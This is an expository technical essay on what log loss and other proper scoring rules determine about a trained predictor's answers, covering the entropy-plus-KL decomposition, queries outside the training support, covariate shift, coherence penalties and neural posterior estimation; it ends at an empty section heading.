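# What Log Loss and KL Training Fix on Queries Outside the Training Distribution

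## What a training loss determines, and for which queries

Many machine-learning systems return probabilities instead of a single answer. For example, a forecasting network reads this morning's measurements and gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Engineers train such a network with a loss, a number that is high when the network put little probability on what then happened, and they adjust the network to make its average loss over many examples as low as they can. For the losses in common use, one can prove that a single set of probabilities achieves the lowest possible average. This proof shows that perfect training would settle the network's answers to questions that the training process can draw, but it leaves the answers to other questions open. The 2025 proposal for an AI system called Scientist AI claims more than the proof supports when it says that the system has no freedom in its output,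 which roughly means that perfect training settles every answer.

### Predictors and their targets

A *query* $x$ is a question for the system. The *predictor* is the trained network, which returns for each query a probability distribution $q(y|x)$ over the possible answers $y$. The *target* $p(y|x)$ is the correct distribution, which the predictor should match. For example, at a weather station the query might be the morning's air pressure and the answer "rain" or "dry". The target is then the frequency of rain on mornings with that pressure. Training queries come from the *training query distribution* $\pi$. Suppose that at this station $\pi$ is uniform between 980 and 1040 hectopascals.

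The target for a Bayesian system is a posterior. A prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data come in, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers the rest to give the posterior. Computing this for each new set of data is often slow, so statisticians increasingly train one network to return posteriors for many queries, which they call *amortized inference*. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, illustrates the method with a thrown ball. A prior supplies throwing angles, a simulator computes how far each throw goes, and the network trains on the resulting pairs until it can take a distance and return a distribution over angles. The distribution for 13 metres has two peaks, because both a low throw and a high one can land there. The trained network can return a distribution for a new distance without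 another simulation.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, extended the idea to whole datasets. Each query is a dataset plus one further input, and the target is the Bayesian prediction for that input given the dataset. Each training step draws a dataset from the prior, hides some of the labels, scores the network's predictions for them, and adjusts the network. They tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of Bayesian models for unknown functions, where the exact predictions can be computed. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. So real networks do approach what the theory below describes, at least on queries like those they trained on.

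A network of this kind returns a distribution for any input in the right format. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defines an amortized algorithm as one that, after a single run, allows inference for any observation with little computation. That inference need not be correct. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes its own network's approximation as "valid only over the support of the training simulator" (roughly, the range of data that the simulator produces), a limit that comes from the training loss.

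### The decomposition of log loss

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the answer that occurred. If the station's predictor gave rain 90 percent and rain fell, the loss is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11. If the day stayed dry, the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30. Now let the target at this pressure be 70 percent. A forecast of 90 percent then costs 0.76 on average, while a forecast of 70 percent costs 0.61, and no forecast costs less than that. The floor of 0.61 is the *entropy* of the target, written $H(p)$. It measures how unpredictable the rain is for someone who knows only the pressure. The excess of 0.15 is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), the expected extra log loss from answering with $q$ when the target is $p$:

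$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y|x)\,\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

That was one query. Training averages over all of them, with $\pi$ supplying the weights, so the quantity that an ideal training run minimizes is

$$L(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot|x)}\big[-\log q(y|x)\big].$$

The theorem is that this equals a constant plus the $\pi$-average of the KL divergence:

$$L(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[H(p(\cdot|x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x))\big].$$

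If the minimum is finite, a predictor is therefore optimal exactly when $q(\cdot|x)=p(\cdot|x)$ *almost everywhere* under $\pi$, meaning for all queries except a set to which $\pi$ gives probability zero.

Write $-\log q$ as $-\log p+\log(p/q)$ and average over the answers to one query. The first term becomes the entropy and the second the KL divergence, and averaging both over $\pi$ gives the formula. The entropy part does not contain $q$, so changing the predictor cannot change it. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $p$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, which is at most $\log 1=0$. The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution. Setting $q=p$ everywhere makes the KL part zero, so any other optimal predictor must also make it zero. An average of non-negative numbers is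 zero only if the numbers are zero almost everywhere, so every optimal predictor equals $p$ on almost every query under $\pi$.

Müller and colleagues prove the formula for their dataset-reading networks. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) had earlier proved a version of the uniqueness result in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, while studying how banks estimate the risk of large losses. They were mainly interested in the constant, which is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve with the information given. A forecaster who receives more information and uses it correctly never has a higher expected loss, and has a strictly lower one unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. If the weather station adds humidity to its query, the target changes and the constant drops, so "the correct distribution" always means correct given what the query contains.

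The condition that the minimum be finite always holds when there is a fixed list of $k$ possible answers, because the entropy cannot exceed $\log k$. It can fail when the number of possible answers is unlimited. For example, if query number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and its answer is equally likely to be any of $2^{2^n}$ possibilities, then each target has finite entropy but the average entropy is infinite. Every predictor then has infinite loss, so every predictor is a minimizer.

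The theorem compares $q$ with every possible predictor, but a given architecture can express only some of them. If it cannot express the target, the best it can do is a compromise that depends on $\pi$. *Causal Inference as Distribution Adaptation* (Zhang, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a model learns outcomes from patients who received a treatment and then predicts outcomes for the whole population. Zhang proves that minimizing the loss over treated patients yields the same function as minimizing it over everybody if every kind of patient has some chance of treatment and the model class contains the true function. If the class lacks the true function, the fit favours the kinds of patient who often get the treatment, at the expense of the others.

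Zhang's result concerns predicted averages, but the argument carries over to whole distributions. The *deployment query distribution* $\lambda$ is the distribution of queries that the predictor receives in use. If every set of queries with probability zero under $\pi$ also has probability zero under $\lambda$, then a predictor that is optimal in training is also optimal in use, however different the two distributions are otherwise. When doctors never give the drug to anyone over eighty, the condition fails, and the training loss does not constrain predictions for patients of that age.

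### Why another score does not help

To see whether a different loss would close the gap, we can look at the alternatives to the logarithm, which statisticians have studied under the name *scoring rules*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) is the standard survey. It treats scores as rewards that a forecaster wants to maximize, but here we reverse the sign so that lower is better. A score is then *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who wants to do well has no reason to report anything except her actual beliefs.

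Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and has a long record in weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Its expected value splits in the same way as log loss does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big]=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

At the weather station, with $p=0.7$ and $q=0.9$, this is $0.21+0.04$. The first term is again a floor that the predictor cannot change, and the second is again a penalty that is zero only when $q=p$. The two scores penalize a given mistake by different amounts, but the same forecast is best under both.

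The same split exists for every strictly proper score with a finite floor. Take the score's expected value when the forecast is the truth and call it the entropy. Call whatever a forecast costs on top of that its divergence, which strict propriety makes positive for every wrong forecast. The proof above then goes through with the new divergence in place of KL. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the result in this generality and add the converse: if the true conditional distribution is always the sole minimizer, up to a set of queries with probability zero, then the score must be strictly proper. (To see this, consider a problem in which the query never varies.)

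Scores that are not strictly proper are worse, because they can reward wrong probabilities at least as much as the true ones, even on common queries. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the zero-one score, which rewards a forecast when the outcome it rates most likely occurs. If the true chance of rain is 70 percent, forecasts of 51, 70 and 99 percent all receive the same score. The zero-one score is therefore proper but does not determine which of these forecasts a predictor will give. The linear score, which equals the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, is not even proper. With the same 70 percent chance of rain, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by forecasting 100 percent.

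Each of these training losses is an average of scores over $\pi$, the distribution from which training draws queries. Changing any predictor's answers on a set of queries with probability zero under $\pi$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged, whichever score is used. An objective that constrains those answers must include something other than a $\pi$-average of scores.

### Three classes of query

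How much the theorem implies about a query depends on where the query lies relative to the *support* of $\pi$, the smallest closed set of queries with probability one. A query is in the support exactly when every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.

Every optimal predictor matches the target exactly on any query with positive probability. If a query has probability zero but lies inside the support, the theorem doesn't guarantee a match on that particular query, only on almost all queries of this kind. It guarantees nothing for queries outside the support.

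The weather station has examples of all three if its barometer fails on one morning in a hundred and logs exactly 1000 hectopascals. That reading has probability 0.01, so an optimal predictor must return the true frequency of rain on such mornings. A reading of exactly 1013 has probability zero, as any single point does in an even spread, but every small interval around it has positive probability. A reading of 1100 lies outside the support, so one optimal predictor may give a 1 percent chance of rain there and another 99 percent, with the same expected loss.

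Changing the predictor's answer at 1013, or at a thousand other isolated readings, would not affect the loss. *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) explains that, in general, a joint distribution determines conditional probabilities only up to a set of probability zero. The usual remedy, also given there, is to require continuity, because two versions of the conditional probability that are continuous at a point of the support agree at that point. In many applications the problem does not arise, since text comes in discrete strings and a computer stores pressure to a limited number of digits. When the possible queries form a finite list, each one either has positive probability or lies outside the support.

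The training loss does not determine a network's predictions at queries outside the support, the *unsampled queries*. In their Gaussian-process experiment, Müller and colleagues drew all inputs uniformly from the unit cube, so with a single input variable the network was trained only on values between 0 and 1. They state that their uniqueness result holds wherever the target "is defined", which is too broad if read loosely. The formula for a Gaussian process gives a definite prediction at 1.5, but training never scores an answer there, so a flexible enough network can reach the minimum loss with any answer at 1.5. The result holds only where the distribution that generates the training data defines the target, and even then only almost everywhere.

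In the thrown-ball example, unlike the query at 1.5, a correct answer may not exist. Suppose no angle in the simulator sends the ball past 20 metres, and someone asks for the posterior given a distance of 30 metres. Bayes' rule divides by the probability density of the observed distance, which is zero here, and the numerator is also zero. The posterior is therefore undefined under the model, but the network will still return a distribution.

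### Endless samples and finite ones

So far $L(q)$ has been a *population loss*, an average over the full distribution of queries and answers, as if training could go on drawing fresh examples for ever. An actual training run has some number $N$ of examples and minimizes the average over those:

$$L_N(q)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(y_i|x_i).$$

For a fixed predictor, this average approaches the population loss as $N$ grows. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses that limit to equate minimizing log loss with minimizing KL divergence to the true distribution. The equivalence holds in the limit, but the theorem describes the minimizer for finite $N$, which can be completely different from the predictor that minimizes the KL divergence.

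The finite-sample loss is also an expected log loss, with a different $\pi$ and a different target. The queries are now drawn from the $N$ training queries, and the target at each is the frequency of the answers in the sample. The theorem therefore still applies, so an optimal predictor matches the sample frequencies at the training queries and can give any answer elsewhere. If the station has recorded a thousand mornings and no pressure occurs twice, each frequency is 0 or 1, and the optimal predictor gives probability one to whatever happened on each recorded morning, for a total loss of zero. This predictor has memorized the sample, and the loss does not determine its predictions at any unrecorded pressure, even in the middle of the range. Networks that do better on unseen queries do so because of their architecture, the way they are trained and checks on held-out data, since minimizing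 the finite-sample loss does not require it.

Simulators help considerably here because they can produce new examples at every step. Müller and colleagues found that their network came closer to the exact posterior as they trained it on more artificial datasets, as one would expect if a long run of fresh samples approximates the population loss. The choice of score also matters when data are limited. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that minimizing the expected score leads to the true distribution with any scoring rule, but that some rules can be less efficient than others on finite samples. Waghmare and Ziegel likewise observe that different scores favour different solutions on such data. A well-chosen score may therefore make better use of the queries in the sample, but it still does not account for queries missing from it.

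Even a training set of millions can contain few examples near a given query. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) trained an amortized model on two million simulated observations and tested it on observations from four known cases. The study measured each test observation's distance from the centre of the training data, scaled by the spread of each component. Three of the four had distances of 0.30, 0.87 and 0.88, against a training median of 0.85. The fourth, a sine curve, had a distance of 2.53. Only about 2,400 of the training observations (0.12 percent) lay farther out, and the model did markedly worse on it. The study attributes this to missing training data rather than too small a network, and classes the sine curve as "outside the training support". By the definition above, that is not certain. Distance from the centre measures how rare an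 observation is, and a rare observation can still lie inside the support, where the population loss would correct the answer if training went on long enough.

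## A small predictor with one rare query and one never asked

The theorem implies that every optimal predictor matches the target on queries with positive probability but may give any answer on queries outside the support. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the difference between the two kinds of query is less sharp in practice. This section uses a predictor small enough to work out by hand to show how much less sharp it is.

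Suppose the weather station wants answers to four queries about the next day. Let A be rain, B strong wind, and C the ferry sailing on time.

| Query | Target | Probability under $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.7 | just under 0.5 |
| P(B) | 0.6 | just under 0.5 |
| P(C) | 0.9 | 0.000001 |
| P(A and B) | depends on how often rain and wind coincide | 0 |

Each training example contains a past day, one of the first three questions about it, and the answer. The examples therefore record rain on some days and wind on others, but never both for the same day. The predictor is a lookup table that stores one probability per query, and training can adjust each one separately. In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, but the table isolates the effect of the loss.

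The expected loss weights each query by $\pi(x)$, so P(A and B), which is never asked, adds nothing. If the other three entries are correct, the loss is 0.641938 nats (the unit of log loss under natural logarithms) whether the entry for P(A and B) is 0.05, 0.42 or 0.99.

Training moves each entry $q_x$ according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the entry changes. With a target of $p_x$, this is

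$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_x}=\pi(x)\,\frac{q_x-p_x}{q_x(1-q_x)}$$

The gradient for P(A and B) is zero at every step of training, so the entry keeps its initial value. In a network, training on the other queries would change this answer as a side effect, but nothing in the loss directs that change toward the right answer. The ferry query has a nonzero gradient, but it is half a million times weaker than the gradient for P(A) would be with the same target and the same wrong answer.

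### The error bound for a rare query

Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess loss, the amount by which the predictor's expected loss exceeds the floor. By the decomposition, $\varepsilon$ is the sum of $\pi(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x$ over all queries, where $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the KL divergence at query $x$. None of these terms is negative, so none can exceed the total:

$$\mathrm{KL}_x\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi(x)}$$

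Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the probabilities themselves. For a yes-or-no query, the KL divergence in nats is at least $2(q-p)^2$, and therefore

$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\pi(x)}}$$

Take $\varepsilon=0.0001$, which is small next to a floor of 0.64. The query P(A) has probability of about one half, so the bound is 0.01 and the table's answer must be between 0.69 and 0.71. For a query with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.07. For the ferry query it is 7, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The same is true of the bound for any query rarer than one in 20,000.

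Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence is large, but a sharper bound would hardly help. The divergence on the ferry query can reach 100 nats if the whole excess falls there, and solving for $q$ directly shows that any answer from about $4\times10^{-49}$ to almost 1 fits within the budget.

Suppose the table gives the ferry a 1 percent chance of sailing when the truth is 90 percent. The expected loss on the ferry query is then 3.82 nats higher than with the correct answer. Averaged over training queries, the mistake adds only 0.0000038 nats, raising the loss from 0.641938 to 0.641941. A test on a million questions drawn from $\pi$ would not reveal it, because even a perfect predictor's average loss would have a standard error of about 0.0003 nats, some eighty times the effect of the mistake. To guarantee by this bound that the ferry answer is within 0.07 of the truth, engineers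 would have to reduce the excess loss to 0.00000001 nats. Testing the ferry query separately would be far easier, since a handful of questions would reveal the mistake.

A predictor with finite expected log loss never gives probability zero to an answer that can occur on a query that training can draw, however rarely. If the table gives the ferry no chance of sailing, the loss is infinite on a day when it sails, and weighting that loss by one in a million leaves it infinite. The same happens if the table is certain that the ferry will sail, because one day in ten it doesn't. The Brier score lacks this property, since an answer of 0 for the ferry adds only 0.81 on that query and 0.00000081 on average. Log loss still allows P(A and B) to be 0, because training never draws that query.

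This protection also depends on drawing the query, which a finite run may never do. The chance of missing a query in all of $N$ independent draws is

$$(1-\pi(x))^N$$

The chance of never drawing the ferry query is about 37 percent after a million draws and 5 percent after three million. In a run that misses it, the ferry entry receives no gradient, just like the entry for P(A and B). The chance that a million draws include the query exactly once is also about 37 percent. In that case, the ferry entry in the best-fitting table is 1 if the ferry sailed that day and 0 if it didn't. Estimating the true frequency with a standard error of 0.03 takes about a hundred ferry days, or a hundred million training examples.

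One bad answer about a ferry may not matter much, but rare queries can make up a large part of what people ask. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They use Good and Turing's estimate that the chance the next observation will be new is approximately the share of observations seen exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, they expect a base model (a language model before any further tuning) to state false birthdays for at least 20 percent of such facts. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier form of the result, in which a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the probability of the facts that training missed. The error in that estimate grows with the size of the corpus, and the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative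 to the number of unseen statements. A model can also state a false birthday when its probabilities are sensible. If it knows nothing about someone, spreading its probability evenly over the year is reasonable, but a date sampled from that distribution will nearly always be wrong.

The lookup table also has room for every query, but a network may not. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a language model of limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who leaves out items that add too little value for their size. For an idealized model that minimizes total loss under a capacity limit, the paper proves that a fact-rich dataset becomes worth learning only when its share of the training mix or the size of the model passes a threshold. Below that threshold, adding the data may bring no benefit. So a network can ignore a rare query even with unlimited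 draws and a perfect optimizer. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the predictor can express the target.

### An infinite list of rare queries

When the list of queries is finite, the bound limits the error on all sampled queries at once. If the rarest query with positive probability has probability $\pi_{\min}$, no answer to a sampled query is off by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2\pi_{\min}}$, which goes to zero as training approaches the optimum. In principle, enough training could bring even the weather station's ferry answer as close to correct as desired.

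This fails with an infinite list. Suppose query number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and every target is 0.9. All the queries have positive probability, so the optimal predictor is unique. A predictor that is correct everywhere except at query $n$, where it answers 0.01, has an excess loss of $3.82\times2^{-n}$. This approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the worst error stays at 0.89. Reaching any given loss above the floor therefore does not limit the worst error. With an excess of 0.0001, a predictor can give the wrong answer to every query after the sixteenth.

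The prediction on each query still becomes accurate as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because the bound for a fixed $n$ shrinks with it. But no loss above the minimum guarantees that the predictions on all queries are accurate to within, say, 0.1. Language has no obvious longest question, so this case resembles a general question-answering system more than the four-row table does.

### When users ask different queries

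So far we have measured average error with the training weights. Users may ask a different mix, the deployment query distribution $\lambda$. Their average KL divergence is

$$\sum_x\lambda(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x=\sum_x\frac{\lambda(x)}{\pi(x)}\,\pi(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x\le M\varepsilon,\qquad M=\sup_x\frac{\lambda(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest factor by which any query is more common in use than in training. If users ask about the ferry once in a hundred queries, that factor is 10,000, and an excess of 0.0001 nats in training could become an average of 1 nat in use. That is more than the floor itself. If they ask P(A and B) even once in a billion queries, the factor is infinite and there is no bound.

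If the ratio is infinite, we can't use the training loss to rule out a large deployment loss, but the deployment loss may still be small. Squared error is never more than 1, so a query that users ask once in a billion times adds at most a billionth to the average. Under log loss, however, an answer of 0 to P(A and B) could make the average infinite.

The ratio can also be infinite when $\pi$ and $\lambda$ have the same support. For example, a query might be a single number drawn from a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation 1 in training and 10 in use. Both distributions can produce numbers arbitrarily far from zero, but $\lambda(x)/\pi(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) uses this as one of its examples when examining a standard remedy, importance weighting. This method multiplies the loss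 on each training example by $\lambda(x)/\pi(x)$, so that the weighted average loss in training has the same expected value as the average loss in use.

The remedy works well when the ratio has an upper limit. Cortes and colleagues also prove a guarantee with slower convergence for unlimited ratios, provided that the average squared ratio over training queries is finite. For two bell curves, this requires the training spread to be more than about 0.71 times the spread in use. In their classification experiment, error fell fairly quickly with more examples when the training spread was 0.75 times the spread in use. When it was 0.3 times, error was still close to 50 percent with 5,000 examples, about what guessing would give. In such cases, a sample contains only a few points far from the centre, and their weights are so large that they determine what the model learns.

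For the station, weighting would multiply the loss on each ferry example by 10,000. This strengthens the gradient but doesn't produce more ferry examples, and P(A and B) has no examples to weight. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the distribution of queries changes but the correct answer to each query stays the same. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the work on covariate shift still assumes either that the ratio has an upper bound or that it is known exactly. Neither assumption is safe for a system that anyone can ask anything.

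### What coherence adds

P(A and B) is not an isolated question, and the rules of probability connect it to P(A) and P(B). *Coherence* is the agreement of a predictor's answers with one another under those rules. To see what it requires here, let $t$ be the probability of rain and wind together and split the possible days into four kinds:

| Kind of day | Probability |
|---|---|
| rain and wind | $t$ |
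| rain only | $0.7-t$ |
| wind only | $0.6-t$ |
| neither | $t-0.3$ |

All four must be at least zero, so $t$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.6, every windy day is rainy, and at 0.3, every day has rain, wind, or both. If rain and wind were independent, $t$ would be 0.42. Each value in the interval describes a possible climate, and the training examples fit them all equally well.

The interval is an instance of what Bruno de Finetti called the fundamental theorem of probability. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, proves that, given probabilities for some events, the coherent probabilities for a further event form a closed interval, which is empty if the given probabilities contradict one another. For larger collections of events, computers can routinely find the endpoints by linear programming. Dickey, in a paper on imprecise probabilities, traces this observation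 back to George Boole.

De Finetti justified coherence with bets. Suppose the table gives 0.2 for P(A and B), below the interval, and the station will buy or sell bets at its stated probabilities, each paying 1 if its event occurs. A visitor sells the station one bet on rain for 0.70 and one on wind for 0.60, and buys one on both together for 0.20, taking in a net 1.10. If there is rain, wind or both, she owes a net 1 and keeps 0.10. On a calm dry day she keeps the full 1.10. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. An answer of 0.42 allows no Dutch book, but neither does 0.31 or 0.59, so the station cannot use the visitor's bets to find out which is right.

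How much coherence helps depends on the other answers. The width of the interval, 0.3, is the distance from the more confident of the two answers (0.7) to certainty. If the station's probability of rain were 0.99, P(A and B) would have to lie between 0.59 and 0.60, which is precise enough for most purposes. The right additional query can determine the value exactly. If training also included a query for the probability of rain or wind or both, with a target of 0.88, the only coherent value for P(A and B) would be $0.7+0.6-0.88=0.42$.

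Coherence can also spread an error. P(A and C), the probability of rain and a punctual ferry, should lie between 0.6 and 0.7. If the ferry entry is wrongly 0.01, the coherent range for P(A and C) is 0 to 0.01, so every coherent answer is badly wrong. A network that fails on rare queries does not improve its answers to unsampled queries by making them agree with its answers to the rare ones.

### Penalizing incoherence

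Log loss alone does not keep a network inside the interval, because it scores one query at a time. An answer of 0.95 for P(A and B) leaves the loss at its minimum even though the table gives wind alone a probability of only 0.6. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that log loss can even reward different answers to two wordings of the same question. Suppose two writers each produce half of the training text, one always asserting a claim and the other always denying it, and the first writes 60 percent of the formal passages and 40 percent of the casual ones. The optimal predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in formal wording and 0.4 in casual wording. Both answers are correct as predictions of the text, but they are inconsistent for a user whose preference for formal language is no evidence about the claim.

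Networks often satisfy the rules fairly well without any explicit penalty. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five language models in English on the rule that A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, and found violations on 0 to 10 percent of items. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. He asked each model for the probability of an event directly and then, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to compute it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two results differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models did much worse when the event was a conjunction of linked claims and the evidence was verbal. On those items, Claude Haiku 5.5's results differed by an average of 0.80 in log-odds (almost 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale), compared with 0.11 on simpler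 fault-diagnosis items.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, likewise found that forecasts were less consistent when questions involved joint events. They asked for forecasts of stock returns and used a linear program to find the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. This profit was higher when they added questions about two stocks jointly than when they asked about each stock separately. The effect was small for the model they studied most closely, about a quarter of a cent per dollar staked. The researchers in these studies could not check which questions lay outside the models' training distributions, so their results are evidence about how networks tend to generalize, which the uniqueness theorem does not cover.

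Engineers can add a penalty for incoherence to the training objective. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the profit of the best Dutch book as the penalty. Computing it requires only the model's own answers and the logical relations between the events, so training can apply it to P(A and B) without any record of rain and wind on the same day. Unlike a proper score, the penalty provides a gradient for a query with no labelled examples. Self-consistency losses in simulation-based inference are a related tool.

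For the lookup table, a simple version measures how far the answer lies outside its interval,

$$V=\max\big(0,\;q_A+q_B-1-q_{AB},\;q_{AB}-\min(q_A,q_B)\big)$$

and adds a multiple of $V^2$ to the loss. With the entries for P(A) and P(B) already correct, training moves an entry of 0.95 for P(A and B) down towards 0.6, where the penalty vanishes, and an entry of 0.05 up towards 0.3. An entry of 0.42 stays where it is. So the final answer still depends on the starting value, though within a narrower range. Andrews makes the same point in general terms: coherence does not determine which probabilities are right, so the penalty has to complement other training signals.

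The penalty can also make a correct answer worse. Suppose training applies it to rain and the ferry when the entry for P(A) is 0.7, the one for P(C) is a correct 0.9, and the one for P(A and C) is 0.05. Coherence requires P(A and C) to be at least 0.6. The penalty pushes equally hard on P(C) and P(A and C), while the log loss that keeps P(C) in place has a weight of only one in a million. If P(A) stays at 0.7, the other two entries move towards each other until they are coherent, with P(A and C) at about 0.33 and P(C) at about 0.63. This makes the ferry forecast worse by 27 percentage points but raises average log loss by only 0.0000002 nats. The combined objective still has its minimum at the correct ferry forecast, but training approaches it slowly because only one query in a million is about the ferry.

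Even then, the penalty constrains only the combinations it is applied to in training. Twenty basic propositions have more than a million conjunctions, so training has to sample them, and the same situation arises as in the previous section. In a lookup table, penalizing every combination except rain and wind would leave P(A and B) as unconstrained as before, unless another penalized query connected it to the rest. A network might generalize to combinations it wasn't trained on, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

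In the experiments so far, training a model to be coherent on some queries has improved its coherence on some others, but not all. Dragonevskiy trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a penalty to make its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to one. The typical guaranteed profit from betting against the model on new negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003 per unit staked. On conjunctions, which the penalty did not cover, the average was 0.070 before training and 0.069 afterwards. Training the same model without the penalty raised this average to 0.118, so the penalty may have prevented some damage. In a follow-up run with more random seeds, training improved coherence on transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), which the penalty also did not cover.

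*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) corrected a model's forecasts instead of training the model. The system asked a forecaster several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove arbitrage opportunities. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it targeted, but not on rules held out for testing, and it did not make them more accurate.

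In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, half of the penalized runs became coherent but inaccurate. In one form of this failure, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, which satisfies the negation rule perfectly because the probabilities of a claim and its negation then add up to one. The follow-up added a Brier score on claims whose truth was known, and eight of its ten main runs stayed coherent and accurate.

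## Neural posterior estimators given data their simulator does not produce

The lookup table's training data did not determine P(A and B), and coherence only narrowed it to an interval. Networks that fit scientific simulators to data allow a cleaner test, because a simulator and a prior together determine the correct posterior for any data set the simulator could produce, however rarely. Researchers can therefore give a network data that almost never appears in training and compare its answer with the correct posterior.

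### Training on simulated data

The method behind the thrown-ball network is called *neural posterior estimation* (NPE). In general, a network $q(\theta|x)$ trains by log loss on parameters $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$ and the data $x$ that the simulator produces from them. The query is the whole data set $x$ and the answer is $\theta$, so the training query distribution $\pi$ is the distribution of simulated data:

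$$p(x)=\int p(x|\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The prior and the simulator determine the training distribution. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) notes that the decomposition of log loss still holds, with the average taken over simulated data. The real data queried in deployment may follow a different distribution.

Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, developed an early neural posterior estimator for simulators whose likelihood $p(x|\theta)$ nobody can write down. Their network takes the data and returns the weights, means and covariances of a Gaussian mixture over the parameters. The established alternative was approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which in its simplest form runs the simulator with parameters from the prior and keeps those whose output lands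 within some tolerance of the observation. This discards most of the simulations, but if the simulator never produces anything like the observation, ABC visibly fails by keeping no parameters, whereas a trained network still returns a distribution.

### How the theorems word the support condition

Papers on amortized inference usually include a theorem that perfect training yields the exact posterior. They differ in how they specify the data for which this holds.

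The main proposition of Papamakarios and Murray does not mention data that the simulator does not produce. It states that, with infinitely many simulations and a network that can express the posterior, the network maximizes the probability of the simulated parameters if and only if it returns the posterior. (If the researcher drew the parameters from a distribution other than the prior, a known factor corrects for that.) They also write that a network trained with the actual prior "will learn the posterior for all x". The proof in the appendix supports a weaker claim. It shows that the loss is at its minimum only when two joint distributions over parameters and data agree "almost everywhere", which here means almost everywhere under the distribution of the simulations.

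One of their experiments shows what the omitted clause can mean in practice. The task was to infer the common centre of two overlapping bell curves from a single observation at 0. A network trained on 10,000 simulations, with parameters from the whole prior range of −10 to 10, learned good posteriors for a wide range of observations. A second network used only 1,800 simulations, most of them with parameters that were plausible given the observation at 0, and was accurate only near 0. Using fewer simulations was sensible for a researcher with one observation to analyse, but the result does not hold "for all x".

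Müller and colleagues make their loose phrase "is defined" more precise in their appendix by requiring the prior to give the query and its dataset a positive density. This excludes the query at 1.5, but the clause still lacks the word "almost".

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) use the broadest wording in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, a paper about failures outside the simulated data. They write that infinite simulated data ensure a "perfect posterior approximation for any data", and they attribute the failures to finite training. This is right for continuous networks if the simulator can produce data near every conceivable observation. Otherwise, even infinite training does not determine the network's answers for data outside the simulator's range.

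Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, more carefully claim only that training makes the network "competent" over the simulator's output. Researchers would like to minimize the average loss over real data, but they cannot compute it, so NPE averages over simulated data instead. This tacitly assumes that real and simulated data have the same distribution, which the paper calls a closed-world assumption.

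### A case with an exact answer

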